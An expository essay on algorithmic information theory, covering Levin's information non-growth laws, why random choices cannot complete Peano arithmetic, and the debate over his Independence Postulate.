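Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability*, avoided both faults by considering everything that programs can extract from the two sequences. For infinite sequences α and β,

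I(α:β) = log Σ 2^(I(x:y) − K(x|α) − K(y|β)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of finite strings x and y. K(x|α) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can look up any bits of α, so it is the cost of extracting x from α. Each pair counts for the bits that x and y share, less the cost of extracting x from α and y from β. If α and β both consist of the same random block of 300 bits followed by zeros, the pair in which x and y are both that block contributes about 2^300, because a short program can copy the block from either sequence.

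The sum in the formula also averages 2^(I(x:y)) over the strings that random programs extract from the two sequences, because 2^(−K(x|α)) is, up to a constant factor, the chance that a random program with access to α prints x. The law for random processing similarly averages 2^I over coin tosses.

For two sequences of zeros, looking up bits does not help, so K(x|α) is practically K(x) and K(y|β) is practically K(y). The exponent becomes I(x:y) − K(x) − K(y), which is −K(x,y). The numbers 2^(−K(x,y)) add up to at most 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the two sequences share nothing beyond a constant. Vereshchagin proves more generally that a sequence printed by a program p carries at most K(p) bits about any other sequence, up to a constant. For example, a short program can print the infinitely many digits of π, so they carry little information about any other sequence.

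Some sequences that no program can print also carry only a bounded amount of information about every other sequence. *Finite Self-Information* studies the sequences that carry finite information about themselves. Levin had asked whether these are exactly the sequences whose beginnings are all as easy to describe as rows of zeros of the same length. The paper shows that some are not. Levin also proposed a simpler formula that counts only pairs in which x and y are the same string. *A Perfect Set of Reals with Finite Self-Information* (2012) lists as an open question whether the simpler formula can give a finite value when the full one gives an infinite value.

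When α and β are finite strings in self-delimiting form, followed by zeros, the formula gives the ordinary I(x:y) up to a constant. Levin notes in *Forbidden Information* that this formula is the smallest extension to infinite sequences that obeys the non-growth law. His 2012 paper constructs the largest such extension and shows that the two agree for a wide class of sequences, including the computable ones, the random ones and the halting sequence.

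### The law for infinite sequences

Let A be a machine that reads α as it needs to and prints an infinite sequence A(α). Then

I(A(α):β) ≤ I(α:β) + K(A) + c.

The proof is shorter than the one for finite strings. A program that prints x from A(α) can work from α instead if it runs A to produce each bit of A(α) it reads. The shortest program that prints x from α is therefore at most K(A) bits longer than the shortest one that prints x from A(α), up to an additive constant. So each term in the sum for A(α) is at most 2^(K(A)) times the matching term for α, up to a constant factor.

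Suppose a randomized system starts with a sequence ρ and draws an infinite sequence ω from a probability distribution that a fixed machine computes from ρ. The average of 2^(I((ρ,ω):β)) is then at most C · 2^(I(ρ:β)), and a gain of d bits has probability at most C · 2^(−d), as in the finite case.

When Levin stated this second inequality, he left unclear what its constant depends on. Vereshchagin supplied the missing proof and showed that the constant depends on the machine that computes the probabilities, not on ρ, ω or the target.

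In each term of the sum, only the factor 2^(−K(x|ρ,ω)) depends on the random sequence ω. Vereshchagin shows that its average over ω is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x|ρ)). A machine with access to ρ can draw ω at random and then run a random program on it. Up to a constant factor, the average is the chance that this machine prints x. That chance can't be much above 2^(−K(x|ρ)), for the same reason that no computable distribution can much exceed the universal probability m. Levin adds up the terms instead of taking the largest because this step averages them one by one, which works for a sum but not for a maximum.

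### A finite list that never declares itself complete

The deterministic law requires the output A(α) to be infinite. Vereshchagin gives an example of what can happen when it is finite. His machine reads a number n and prints it, then runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel. Whenever a program stops, the machine appends that program's result to its output. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the output eventually stops changing. But the machine keeps running the programs that never stop, and nothing in its behaviour shows that the last result has arrived.

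Let n be 1,000. The input has a complexity of about 17 bits, and the machine's program is short. The completed output has a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits or more. The complete list reveals the first string missing from it, which no program of 1,000 bits or fewer prints. If the list had a much shorter description, the missing string would have one too. Nearly all of these bits are information about the halting sequence, because someone who knew that sequence could compile the list from n alone.

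If the machine also prints a zero at the end of every round to show that it is still running, its output is infinite and still contains every result. But a short program can print this entire output from n, so by Vereshchagin's theorem on computable sequences it carries only about as much information as n. The other thousand bits come from the fact that the first output ends. A person who receives that output as a finished string knows that no more results will come, which nobody watching the machine knows.

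The earlier bound for a program that rewrites its state allowed a gain of K(N) bits after N rounds, and Vereshchagin's machine stays within it in every round. If N is large enough for the list to be complete, a short program can produce the complete list from n and N, so N must have a complexity of nearly 1,000 bits. A number such as 10^100, or 2 to the power of 10^100, has a far shorter description, so the list is still incomplete after that many rounds. *On Quantum Noncompression* (Epstein, 2015) gives a bound for finite strings extracted from an infinite sequence. Such a string carries at most as much information about the halting sequence as that infinite sequence did, plus the length of the shortest program that extracts the string. A program that prints the complete list from n and then stops therefore needs almost 1,000 bits of instructions.

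Those instructions could consist of one number. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Someone who knows this number can run all the programs until that many have halted, and then knows that the rest never will. *Hypercomputation* applies the same method to any group of computations. For a million programs, 20 bits are enough to record how many halt, and that number is enough to work out which ones do.

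### How much such a process can gain

Epstein found a general limit on these gains in *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms*. It covers every machine B that, started on x, at some point prints B(x) and never changes it again, whether or not the machine stops. With H for the halting sequence,

I(B(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + I((x,y);H) + c.

The new term, I((x,y);H), is the number of bits that access to the halting sequence saves in describing x and y together. In Vereshchagin's example, the target y is the complete list, so the term is about 1,000 bits, and the machine gains nearly that much.

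Epstein's proof treats the gain as a score on a statistical test, as in the randomized case. If the pair (x,y) comes from the universal distribution, the average of 2^gain is at most a constant. A machine with access to the halting sequence can approximate 2^gain from below. Up to a constant factor, 2^(I((x,y);H)) is the largest score with these two properties, so the gain can't exceed I((x,y);H) by more than a constant.

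By the same argument, pairs with a large extra term are rare. A computable random process produces a pair whose extra term is d bits or more with probability at most about 2^(−d). Suppose a closed system seeks a password that someone chose by tossing coins, and the system's designers knew nothing unusual about the halting sequence. Then the extra term is almost certainly small, and running for ever while revising its answer without limit won't help the system find the password.

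The term has to refer to the pair because x and y may each look unrelated to the halting sequence on their own. Let h be the first 1,000 binary digits of the halting probability, which is the chance that the reference machine stops when it runs on coin tosses. A process that keeps finding halting programs and adding up their probabilities eventually gets all of these digits right. Let x be the result of 1,000 separate coin tosses, and let y be x with a bit flipped wherever h has a 1, as in the one-time pad. Neither x nor y carries information about the other or about the halting sequence. But a process that starts from x can approximate h, flip the corresponding bits and arrive at y, a gain of 1,000 bits.

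For a program f that does stop on x, even if it runs for ever on other inputs, Epstein proves a stricter bound:

I(f(x);H) ≤ I(x;H) + c.

A system that marks its answer as final by stopping thus adds no information about the halting sequence.

### Guesses that converge to the truth

Vereshchagin's machine only adds to its output, whereas a limit computation may also change what it has already printed. In each round t, it produces a guess, 0 or 1, for each question x, and it changes its guess for any given x only finitely often. The logicians Shoenfield and Putnam and the computer scientist Gold studied such processes between 1959 and 1967.

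The process can start by guessing that a given program never halts, then run the program and change the guess if it stops. Each guess changes at most once and is eventually right, so a short program with no data converges, bit by bit, to the entire halting sequence. Herbert notes in *Mutual Information and Weak Lowness Notions* that any sequence from which a program can compute the halting sequence carries infinite information about itself. The information gained by a limit computation therefore has no upper bound.

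A limit computation can reach exactly the sets of answers that an ordinary program could compute if it could look up bits of the halting sequence. This result is called the limit lemma. Given such a program, we can run it in each round with the current guesses in place of the true bits. It looks up only finitely many bits before it answers, so once the guesses for those bits are right, its answer is right and stays right. Conversely, given a limit computation and access to the halting sequence, we can write a program that searches for a change of guess after round t and stops if it finds one. The halting sequence shows whether that program stops. We try t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until we find a t for which the program never stops, and the guess at that round is final. A limit computation can therefore reach even a completion of Peano arithmetic, since the halting sequence is enough to compute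 one.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) applies the lemma to agents that revise their own code, and states it relative to any outside source the agent may consult. If a program could compute, for each question, a round after which the guess never changes, it could wait for that round and read off the answer, so the questions would have been computable all along. The same is true if the program could only pick a round in which the guess is right, even if the guess might change later. Lu also shows that no single procedure can find a safe stopping round for every limit computation, even if each guess changes at most once.

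Developers often stop a process when its score has not changed for several rounds. Lu allows that such a rule may be reliable for a restricted family of problems under further assumptions. But the rule is itself a program, so adding it turns the whole process into an ordinary computation. The same is true when an agent improves its code, then the procedure that improves its code, and so on for any number of levels. As long as the agent finishes and gives an answer, one fixed machine can simulate all the levels together, so adding a level does not have the effect of taking a limit.

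### A closed system that runs for ever

A closed system may therefore come to hold true answers that it can't certify. For example, a system can guess that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, search for a counterexample, and change its answer if it finds one. The guess is either right from the start or corrected when the search reaches a counterexample, so the system ends up with the correct answer for good. But if the statement is true, the search never shows that it is.

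The system can also keep a table of guesses about whether each program of up to n bits halts. After some round every entry is correct, and the table contains about n bits of information about the halting sequence, although the system may have started with hardly any. The system can certify each "yes" because it has seen the program stop. It can also certify some of the "no" entries, for example by proving that a program is stuck in a loop. No correct proof method can certify every "no", because searching through its proofs while running the programs would then solve the halting problem.

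If the system has a rule for when to publish the table, such as a billion rounds without a change, the published table is the output of a program that stops. By Epstein's stricter bound, it carries no more information about the halting sequence than the system had at the start, apart from a constant. For large n, a table published under any such rule must contain errors. The same limit applies to a user who reads the table after N rounds, if N was chosen for reasons unrelated to the halting sequence. The correct table appears only after a number of rounds that takes nearly n bits to describe, and neither the user nor the system has that number.

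## Why chance cannot complete Peano arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. A completion of PA is a consistent extension that settles every statement in its language. David Hilbert asked whether mathematicians could extend PA to a completion. If PA is consistent, completions exist, since in principle we could build one by going through all the statements in order and adding each one that does not contradict PA or the statements already added. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no program can list the axioms of a completion.

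Levin points out that this result excludes only completions that an algorithm produces, and mathematicians may have other means. In a text from 1961, Gödel wrote that new axioms "again and again become evident" from the meaning of the basic concepts, and that no machine can imitate this. He thought his theorem left open the possibility of answering every clear yes-or-no question in mathematics this way.

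Chance is the simplest means that goes beyond an algorithm. Levin admits that nobody proposes to choose axioms by tossing coins, but if coin tosses could complete PA, Gödel's theorem would not show that the task is impossible.

### Tasks that defeat algorithms but not dice

Coin tosses do not help a machine with a task that only one infinite sequence solves. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a machine with coin tosses prints a particular infinite sequence with positive probability, an ordinary program can print it too. After some finite run of first tosses, the machine prints that sequence with probability greater than one half. A program that has those first tosses built in can simulate the continuations and find each bit by majority vote. No ordinary program can print the halting sequence, so a machine with coin tosses cannot print it with positive probability.

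Randomness can help when a task has many solutions. For example, no program can print, for every n, a string of n bits that cannot be compressed to half its length, because for large n the program and n together would be a much shorter description of the string. But a thousand coin tosses will almost always produce such a string, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of a thousand bits.

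Levin also uses the example of tiling. The task is to cover an infinite plane with square tiles so that the colours of touching edges match, using a palette of finitely many kinds of tile. Berger and Myers constructed palettes that can tile the plane, but only in patterns that no program can print. Durand, Levin and Shen later found a palette for which the complexity of the pattern around a square frame always grows in proportion to the size of the frame. Levin saw that this stronger result casts doubt on the usual interpretation of the earlier one, that nobody could lay the tiles, because coin tosses also produce complex sequences. For some palettes, every tiling encodes a random sequence, and someone can lay the tiles by rolling dice.

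Levin also mentions an artificial theory that no program can complete, although random choices complete it with a probability of 99 percent. One such theory has basic statements p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, which have no content, and a completion has to choose between each statement and its negation. We run all programs in parallel, and when program number e has printed e + 7 bits, we add an axiom that excludes every series of choices beginning with those bits. If a program could list a completion, some program would print the corresponding choices, and the axiom for that program would exclude them. But random choices violate the axiom for program e with a probability of only 2^(−(e+7)). These probabilities add up to less than 1 percent, so tossing a coin for each statement gives a consistent completion more than 99 percent of the time.

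### Why arithmetic is different

The reason PA does not allow this involves the universal partial predicate u, which takes a program and an input for that program. If the program stops on that input with the answer 0 or 1, u has that value. Otherwise, u is undefined. A total extension of u gives 0 or 1 on every input and agrees with u wherever u is defined.

Every completion of PA gives a total extension of u. For each program, we look up whether the completion contains the statement that the program prints 1. If the program stops, PA can prove what it prints, so the answer is correct. If it never stops, either answer will do. Conversely, a program can turn any total extension of u into a completion of PA, so the two tasks are equally hard.

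No program U can compute a total extension, because another program could run U on that other program's own code and give the opposite answer. If we toss a coin for each input instead, we are wrong for about half of the programs that stop with an answer, so we will certainly make a mistake eventually. The artificial theory avoided this because each program excluded only a small share of the possible choices.

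*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) shows that whether chance can succeed depends on the number of permitted answers. The task is to name, for each n, a number below q(n) that differs from whatever the nth computation in a suitable list prints. If q(n) = n², the probability that random guesses from n = 2 onwards all succeed is at least one half. If q(n) = n, that probability is zero, and no cleverer use of randomness has a positive chance. Chance can succeed exactly when the sum of 1/q(n) over all n is finite. In arithmetic, each question has only two possible answers, so the sum is infinite and chance fails.

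### A program that contradicts the likeliest guesses

Levin's proof uses a program P that contradicts whole groups of guesses at once. Each guess is a table that assigns an answer, 0 or 1, to every n-bit input. A table's weight is its universal probability given n, and the weights of all the tables add up to at most 1.

For each n, P goes through the n-bit inputs in order. At each input, it divides the tables that agree with all its answers so far into those with a 0 at this input and those with a 1. P cannot compute the weights of these two groups exactly, but it can approximate them from below by running more and more programs. It waits until one group's weight exceeds 2^(−n), then gives the answer that contradicts that group.

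Each answer therefore eliminates tables with a combined weight of more than 2^(−n). Since the total weight is at most 1, P gives fewer than 2^n answers. There are 2^n inputs, so P waits forever on some input x_n. Neither group then weighs more than 2^(−n), so the surviving tables have a combined weight of at most 2 · 2^(−n). For n = 10, P answers at most 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs, and the surviving tables weigh at most 1/512.

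P is a program, so u contains all its answers, and every total extension of u must contain one of the surviving tables. (The code of P makes the inputs to u longer by a fixed number of bits, which affects only the constants.)

Someone who knows x_n can run P on every earlier input to find exactly which tables survive. Because the survivors had so little weight before, that person can describe each one in about n fewer bits than they could without x_n. Every surviving table therefore carries about n bits of information about x_n.

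The last step replaces x_n with the digits of a fixed number ρ. A program can approximate ρ from below, but the binary digits of ρ are random. Levin calls such a number a random enumerable real, and the halting probability is one example. Let ρ_n be the first n + K(n) binary digits of ρ. A program can also approximate x_n from below, by tracking P as it advances. When two such approximations run side by side, the one with the more complex final value settles last, and Levin takes enough digits of ρ for that to be ρ_n. Someone who has ρ_n can run both approximations until the one for ρ reaches ρ_n, then read x_n from the other.

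The main theorem of *Forbidden Information* follows. If U is total on the n-bit inputs and extends u there, then

I(U:ρ_n) ≥ n − K(K(n)|n) − c.

The term K(K(n)|n) is the small number of bits needed to specify K(n) to someone who knows n. For n = 1,000, K(n) is at most about 17, so a few bits are enough. The number ρ is the same for every U, so all completions of PA, however much they differ, carry information about the same target, Levin's "password".

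### The odds of a lucky completion

By the law for randomized processing, the probability of gaining d bits about a fixed target is at most C · 2^(−d). A randomized program that knows nothing about ρ at the start therefore produces a total extension of u on the n-bit inputs with a probability of at most

C · 2^(−n + K(K(n)|n)).

Levin notes that the small correction disappears if we measure information relative to n, which leaves C · 2^(−n).

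A simple method comes close to this bound. It guesses how many n-bit inputs u is defined on, runs u on all n-bit inputs at once until that many runs have returned a value, and assigns 0 to the remaining inputs. There are 2^n + 1 possible counts, so a random guess is correct with probability about 2^(−n).

These odds are better than they look, because the table has 2^n entries. Tossing a coin for each of a million entries would almost never give a correct table, but guessing the count succeeds about once in a million attempts. Levin shows a similar result for every task in which a program can eventually detect any mistake, including all tilings and all completions of theories. A randomized program can produce the first N bits of a solution with a probability of roughly 1/(N log² N). A completion of PA must carry information about the password, and the amount grows only with the logarithm of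 the number of questions answered. But it grows without limit, so the chance of completing the whole theory is zero.

Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare had already proved in 1972 that this chance is zero. Their result implies that the probability of answering all the n-bit questions tends to zero as n grows, and Levin's corollary adds the rate. Bienvenu and Porter call a task "deep" if a program can calculate, for every k, a length at which the chance of producing the beginning of a solution falls below 2^(−k).

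Bienvenu and Porter find other deep tasks, one of which resembles the easy task of producing an incompressible string. This harder task is to produce an infinite sequence in which every block, wherever it starts, has a complexity of at least, say, half its length minus a fixed constant. Coin tosses fail because they eventually produce arbitrarily long runs of heads, whose complexity is too low. They prove that no other randomized method works either, and that every solution to a deep task carries infinite information about the halting probability.

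In 2006, Frank Stephan gave another proof of the result of Jockusch and Soare. His theorem concerns Martin-Löf random sequences, whose beginnings cannot be compressed by more than a constant number of bits. Coin tosses produce such a sequence with probability 1. Stephan proved that if a program can compute a completion of PA from a Martin-Löf random sequence, then a program can also compute the halting sequence from the same sequence. By the 1956 theorem, coin tosses produce a sequence that allows this with probability zero.

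Stephan's argument does not apply to a completion that someone finds by other means, such as Gödel's insight into new axioms. Barmpalias and Wang (2022) note in *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* that some completions are not enough to compute the halting sequence. Levin's theorem is more general, since it shows that these completions also carry unlimited information about ρ.

Barmpalias and Wang also prove that two random sequences can hold a completion between them. If a random sequence x can be computed from a completion but is not enough to recover it, then a second random sequence y can be computed from the completion such that x and y together are enough to recover it. If the completion does not yield the halting sequence, Stephan's theorem implies that neither x nor y alone yields any completion. As with the one-time pad, the information lies in the relation between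 the two sequences. Two sequences generated by separate coin tosses form such a pair with probability zero.

### Information that no program can read off

Two observations seem to contradict Levin's theorem. Andrei Muchnik noted that if a sequence can be computed from every total extension of u, an ordinary program can compute it without any extension. Laurent Bienvenu noted that for some total extensions U, K(ρ_n|U) is still about n. Such a U barely shortens the shortest description of ρ_n, although it supposedly carries about n bits of information about ρ_n.

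Levin's definition conditions on a string's shortest program, which reveals both the string and its complexity. Let U_n be the part of U that covers the n-bit inputs. U_n alone may not be enough to work out how many of these inputs u has a value for, but U_n together with its complexity K(U_n) is. From that number, one can find which inputs have values and what the values are.

The missing number is large enough to account for the whole discrepancy. U_n has 2^n entries, so its complexity can be close to 2^n, a number that takes about n bits to write down. Bienvenu and Porter prove that the complexity is almost that large for extensions that do not help to compute the halting probability. The length of such a table's shortest description does help to compute it.

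One could object that information nobody can extract should not count as an obstacle. This would weaken Levin's argument for the wider claim that insight cannot complete arithmetic either, but not the result about chance, which follows directly from the low weight of the surviving tables. Levin's argument uses a definition of information under which a string carries full information about its own complexity. If we instead measured the information in x about y as K(y) − K(y|x), the completions in Bienvenu's observation would carry almost none about ρ_n, and the argument would not exclude them.

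### What logicians made of the result

Levin gave a plenary talk on the theorem at the 2003 meeting of the Association for Symbolic Logic in Chicago. Urquhart (2003) reported on the meeting in *ASL Annual Meeting*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, and a discussion followed about how much of the result was new.

The logician Stephen Simpson agreed that physical or random devices would not get around Gödel's theorem. But Simpson (2003), in *ASL Annual Meeting*, asked whether Levin's results amounted to two well-known theorems, which state that coin tosses are enough to compute a completion of a certain artificial theory that no program can complete, but not enough to compute a completion of PA. A month later, Simpson traced both theorems to the 1972 paper by Jockusch and Soare. After looking at Levin's paper, he described its results as refinements, stated in terms of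 mutual information, a notion new to him. He credited Levin with making clear what the old theorems mean for the hope of overcoming incompleteness by chance.

Simpson had also written that the 99 percent for the artificial theory could be 100 percent, but withdrew this two days later. With probability 1, some program can compute a completion from the coin tosses, for example after changing finitely many of them. Levin's claim was about using each toss directly to choose an axiom from a pair. This can succeed with a probability as close to 1 as we like, but never 1. If the probability were 1, every possible run of choices would be consistent, and a program could complete the theory by always taking the first axiom of each pair.

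*Message from Leonid Levin* restated the theorem for the list and argued that it makes the task impossible "no matter what methods are allowed", including formal proof and random choice. Simpson objected that the methods might include an oracle for the halting problem, a device that gives the answers. He was right mathematically, because the theorem shows that a completion must carry information about ρ, and a device that already had this information could supply one. To rule out such devices, Levin needs the Independence Postulate, which extends the theorem to physical processes.

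### Random axioms that are true but prove nothing new

Even if chance cannot complete PA, it might still add to it. Gregory Chaitin showed that, for some constant c, PA cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than c. But if we toss a coin n times, the probability that the resulting string x has complexity below n − 1,000 is less than 2^(−1000). For large n, we can therefore add "x has complexity at least n − 1,000" as a new axiom, practically certain that it is true and that PA could not have proved it. In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) investigated whether such axioms lead to any interesting theorems. They use a version of complexity in which programs need not be self-delimiting.

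Adding random axioms to PA does not help to prove any statement chosen in advance. Suppose the axiom says that an n-bit string x has a complexity of at least n − 10, which is false for at most one string in 1,024. Suppose also that some statement follows from the axiom for more than one string in 1,024. PA can prove that the axiom is true for at least one of those strings, and the statement follows whichever string it is, so PA can already prove the statement without a new axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues extend this argument to any series of random axioms. If the series proves a given statement with a probability greater than the total risk of adding a false axiom, PA can prove the statement without the series.

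But the proof in PA may be much longer, because it has to deal with the strings one by one. Bienvenu and colleagues show that random axioms can shorten some proofs drastically, unless NP and PSPACE, two classes of computational problems, are the same, which few computer scientists expect.

A carefully chosen string is far more useful than a random one. Let r_n be the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, with a complexity of at least n. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* shows that adding the single axiom that r_n has this complexity lets PA settle the halting problem for all programs of up to n − c bits, where c is a constant. Every n-bit string before r_n has a program shorter than n bits, so we can run all the short programs until each of these strings has appeared. If a program of up to n − c bits stopped after that point, we could use its running time as the time limit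 in a search for r_n, which would give r_n a description shorter than n bits and contradict the axiom. So every program of up to n − c bits that is still running at that point will run forever.

The axioms must state the complexity of every r_n precisely. If they understate it by a suitable multiple of log n, they no longer prove all the true statements that programs run forever. Most other incompressible strings are of little use, even in large numbers. For any statement that PA cannot prove, we can choose 1,023 out of every 1,024 strings of each length so that adding true axioms about them leaves the statement unprovable. Coin tosses produce r_n with probability 2^(−n), about the chance of guessing how many n-bit inputs u has a value for.

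## The Independence Postulate, which extends the theorem to physical processes

Every completion of PA carries unlimited information about one fixed number, and neither programs nor coin tosses can supply that information. But a mathematician who reflects on new axioms may be using some other process, and no theorem establishes which processes occur in the physical world. Levin therefore adds an unproved principle about the physical world, the Independence Postulate.

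### The later statement and the earlier ones

In the published version of *Forbidden Information*, Levin takes a sequence X that someone can define with an n-bit mathematical statement, for instance in the language of PA or set theory. He also takes a sequence Y that someone can locate in the physical world with k bits of instructions, such as an internet address. The postulate is that

I(X:Y) < k + n + c,

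where c is a small constant, the same for every X and Y. Both sequences may hold far more than k + n + c bits. The postulate limits only what they share.

The bound must include n because otherwise we could violate it by looking at the world first and then defining X to match. If we define X by quoting a newspaper page bit by bit, X is identical to the page, but the definition is as long as the page. The bound must include k for a similar reason. A list of all 20-bit strings contains the first 20 bits of the halting probability, but directions to that entry take 20 bits.

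In his 1984 paper, Levin considered a sequence produced by a physical process with a reference R, such as the bibliographical details of a book, and a sequence specified by a mathematical property P. He predicted that the two sequences share fewer than |R| + |P| bits, where |R| and |P| are the lengths of the two descriptions. This bound has no added constant, although complexity itself is defined only up to a constant. The 1984 version also requires the property to be non-recursive, which means roughly that no program can replace it, whereas the later version allows any mathematical definition.

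An older report, *A Concept of Independence with Applications in Various Fields of Mathematics* (Levin, 1980), does not mention lengths. It postulates that a physically generated sequence is independent of any sequence whose definition does not refer to physical events. Levin called this the "autonomy of the physical world" and related it to the idea of causality in physics.

If X and Y are the same sequence, the information they share is the sequence's whole complexity. The postulate then means that anything with a short mathematical definition and a short address also has a short program. Epstein (2023), in *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics*, applies this to the first m digits of the halting probability. These digits can be defined in on the order of log m bits, but their complexity is about m, so the address of any place where they are written must be nearly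 m bits long. The observable universe is 8.8 × 10^26 metres across and a transistor is about 2 × 10^(−9) metres long, so about 355 bits are enough to number every transistor-sized cube in the observable universe. Epstein concludes that a sequence whose shortest address exceeds a thousand bits cannot exist in nature.

### All mathematical publications and all arithmetical truths

Levin's main example compares a library of all mathematical publications with the list of true statements of arithmetic that have fewer than 10^10 symbols. One page in the language of set theory can define the list, and another can direct someone to all mathematics published up to a given date. Two pages come to a few tens of thousands of bits, so the postulate allows the library and the list to share about that much information. The list has a complexity of roughly a billion bits or more, because it settles the halting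 problem for programs of about that length.

The library can contain a great many true theorems and still stay within this limit, because the usual axioms of set theory fit on a page, and a program that has them can list everything they imply, published or not. The theorems therefore add practically no information about arithmetic to what the axioms already contain, however much work it took to find them. Mathematicians could raise the total only by adopting correct axioms that do not follow from the old ones, as Gödel hoped they would keep doing. The postulate allows some new axioms of this kind but limits how much information they can add. Waiting hardly raises that limit, since a later date adds only a few bits to the directions.

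Levin jokes that this should not trouble anyone, because the truths of arithmetic in turn have little information about the stock market.

### The argument from explanation

Levin calls his argument for the postulate "inductive". The complicated processes we observe seem to have explanations in terms of simpler ones. These explanations use deterministic and random models, and by the non-growth law neither kind adds information about a target. If a complicated process produced unlimited information about a mathematical sequence, the source would have to be some simpler process inside it. Repeating this step leads to an elementary process that has no further explanation. The 1984 paper applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. According to physics, the universe developed by computable equations from the random motion of hot plasma, with more randomness entering through observation.

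A physical process starts from whatever earlier processes left behind, so the argument needs the full strength of Levin's theorem, which holds for all starting data. A weaker result, that a randomized program with no data has almost no chance of printing the digits of the halting probability, is much easier to prove but does not cover this case.

Levin grants that elementary, unexplained sources of information "cannot be ruled out". Suppose the binary digits of some physical constant were the digits of the halting probability. Directions for measuring the constant would be short, nothing simpler would explain its value, and any process sensitive enough to its value could use the digits. No theorem excludes such a constant, and neither do measurements, because physicists know the best-measured constants to only about a dozen decimal digits, or 40 bits. Levin proposes assuming that no such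 source exists.

*On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009) proposes a statistical test of the premise that physical processes are algorithmic or random. The test compares data from images, hard drives and DNA with the output of abstract machines such as cellular automata. Even a close match would not rule out Levin's exception, because an unexplained source could lie in some process that affects none of these data.

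Levin also values the postulate because it simplifies several mathematical theories. For example, he took a version of arithmetic that also makes statements about arbitrary sequences and added the postulate as an axiom, along with the assumption that some sequences are not computable. The resulting theory proves the same facts about numbers as ordinary arithmetic, and any essential strengthening would break this agreement. The axiom is therefore mathematically harmless, but this result has no bearing on whether physical processes obey it.

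### Comparison with the Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis is the widely accepted claim that a program can compute anything a realizable method can. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Levin presents his postulate as a modification of this thesis. In *Forbidden Information*, he compares the two on four points, ordered from least to most relevant.

People generate sequences that no short program could produce whenever they toss coins or hold elections. Only sequences with a mathematical definition have to be computable for anyone to generate them. Levin is careful to include this condition in the postulate, while statements of the Church–Turing thesis rarely include it.

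Every finite sequence is computable, because a program can contain the whole sequence and print it. The Church–Turing thesis therefore does not restrict any observed data, all of which is finite. The Independence Postulate applies to finite sequences, such as a file of a million bits, as well as to infinite ones.

Levin also considers the postulate easier to argue for than the Church–Turing thesis, because the non-growth law supports the postulate, while people usually defend the thesis with vague reasoning. However, the law covers processes that a program can carry out or whose probabilities a program can compute. To apply it to physics, we must first assume that physical processes are of this kind, which is close to a Church–Turing thesis for physics.

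The Church–Turing thesis only excludes generating the target itself, whereas the postulate excludes every sequence with significant information about it. This difference matters most for arithmetic. PA has infinitely many completions, and the one that mathematicians would reach by insight need not be mathematically definable. The Church–Turing thesis, stated explicitly, applies only to mathematically defined sequences, so it does not exclude such a completion. The postulate excludes it because all completions carry information about the same number.

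### Comparison with the second law of thermodynamics

Levin compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. A ship cannot run its engines just by cooling the sea, although the sea contains plenty of energy. He regards both as postulates that cannot be proved but have proven arguments in their favour.

The two principles share some of their mathematics. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* measures the entropy of a physical state, in the simplest case, by the length of the shortest program that identifies the state at a suitably coarse scale. It then derives from another of Levin's conservation laws that this entropy seldom decreases. Small decreases can happen, just as luck can add a few bits about a target. The derivation assumes that, at the coarse scale, the present state alone fixes the probabilities of later states. It is not yet known which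 physical systems approximately satisfy this assumption, and the derivation does not cover quantum mechanics. Each principle therefore combines a proven inequality with an unproven assumption about nature.

The evidence for the Independence Postulate is very different from the evidence for the second law of thermodynamics. Every engine tests the second law, and a machine that broke it would visibly do work, whereas a machine that broke the postulate would only print bits, which would be harder to recognize as a violation.

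### Whether anyone could recognize a violation

A sequence would violate the postulate if it had a short address but contained a lot of information about a target with a short definition. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) calls this an "information leak".

Luck could in principle cause a violation of the postulate. Epstein imagines assigning a random sequence of a trillion bits to every internet address. Under the older internet standard there are 2^32 addresses, so the chance that one of the sequences consists of the first trillion digits of the halting probability is at most 2^(32 − 10^12). More attempts would improve the odds, but the successful attempt's address would lengthen at the same rate, so the chance of success at a short address remains negligible.

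A box that printed the right digits would be very hard to recognize. Suppose a program could certify the first 1,000 digits of the halting probability, accepting the correct string and no other. We could run it on all 1,000-bit strings in parallel and print the one it accepts. The program and this search would together describe the digits, so the program must itself be nearly 1,000 bits long, and anyone who can confirm that the box supplies the information must already have it.

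We can check some of the box's answers by running a program or finding a proof, but a fast ordinary computer could also have found any answer we confirm this way. A long record of correct answers would therefore show that the box is remarkable, but not that it breaks the postulate.

Physicists might still come to believe in a violation indirectly, if a theory that had passed many other tests implied that such a box was possible.

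### Hypercomputation

Some researchers have argued that physics may permit hypercomputation, the computation of something no program can compute, such as the halting sequence. Such a device would have a short address and unlimited information about a target with a short definition, so it would refute the postulate. Porter (2015), in *Mutual Information, the Independence Postulate, and Depth*, objects that the postulate rules out all these proposals at once: "Such a strong conclusion ought not come for free."

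Levin can answer that he offers a postulate, not a proof, and that a hypercomputer would be the kind of elementary source he admits he cannot exclude. But he would then be conceding Porter's point. Someone who thinks hypercomputation may be possible already doubts that all physical processes reduce to computable and random ones, and the inductive argument gives them no independent reason to change their mind.

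### Quantum measurements and possible transformations

Quantum computers do not threaten the postulate in this way. According to *What is Computation?*, the transcript of a panel discussion, Richard Feynman observed in 1981 that classical computers seem unable to simulate quantum systems efficiently. This difficulty concerns speed. If a program can compute the settings of the experiment, it can still calculate the probability of each measurement result, however slowly, and Levin's law for randomized processing then applies. Levin notes that quantum amplitudes behave somewhat differently from probabilities, but he does not expect them or any later addition to physics to allow leaks.

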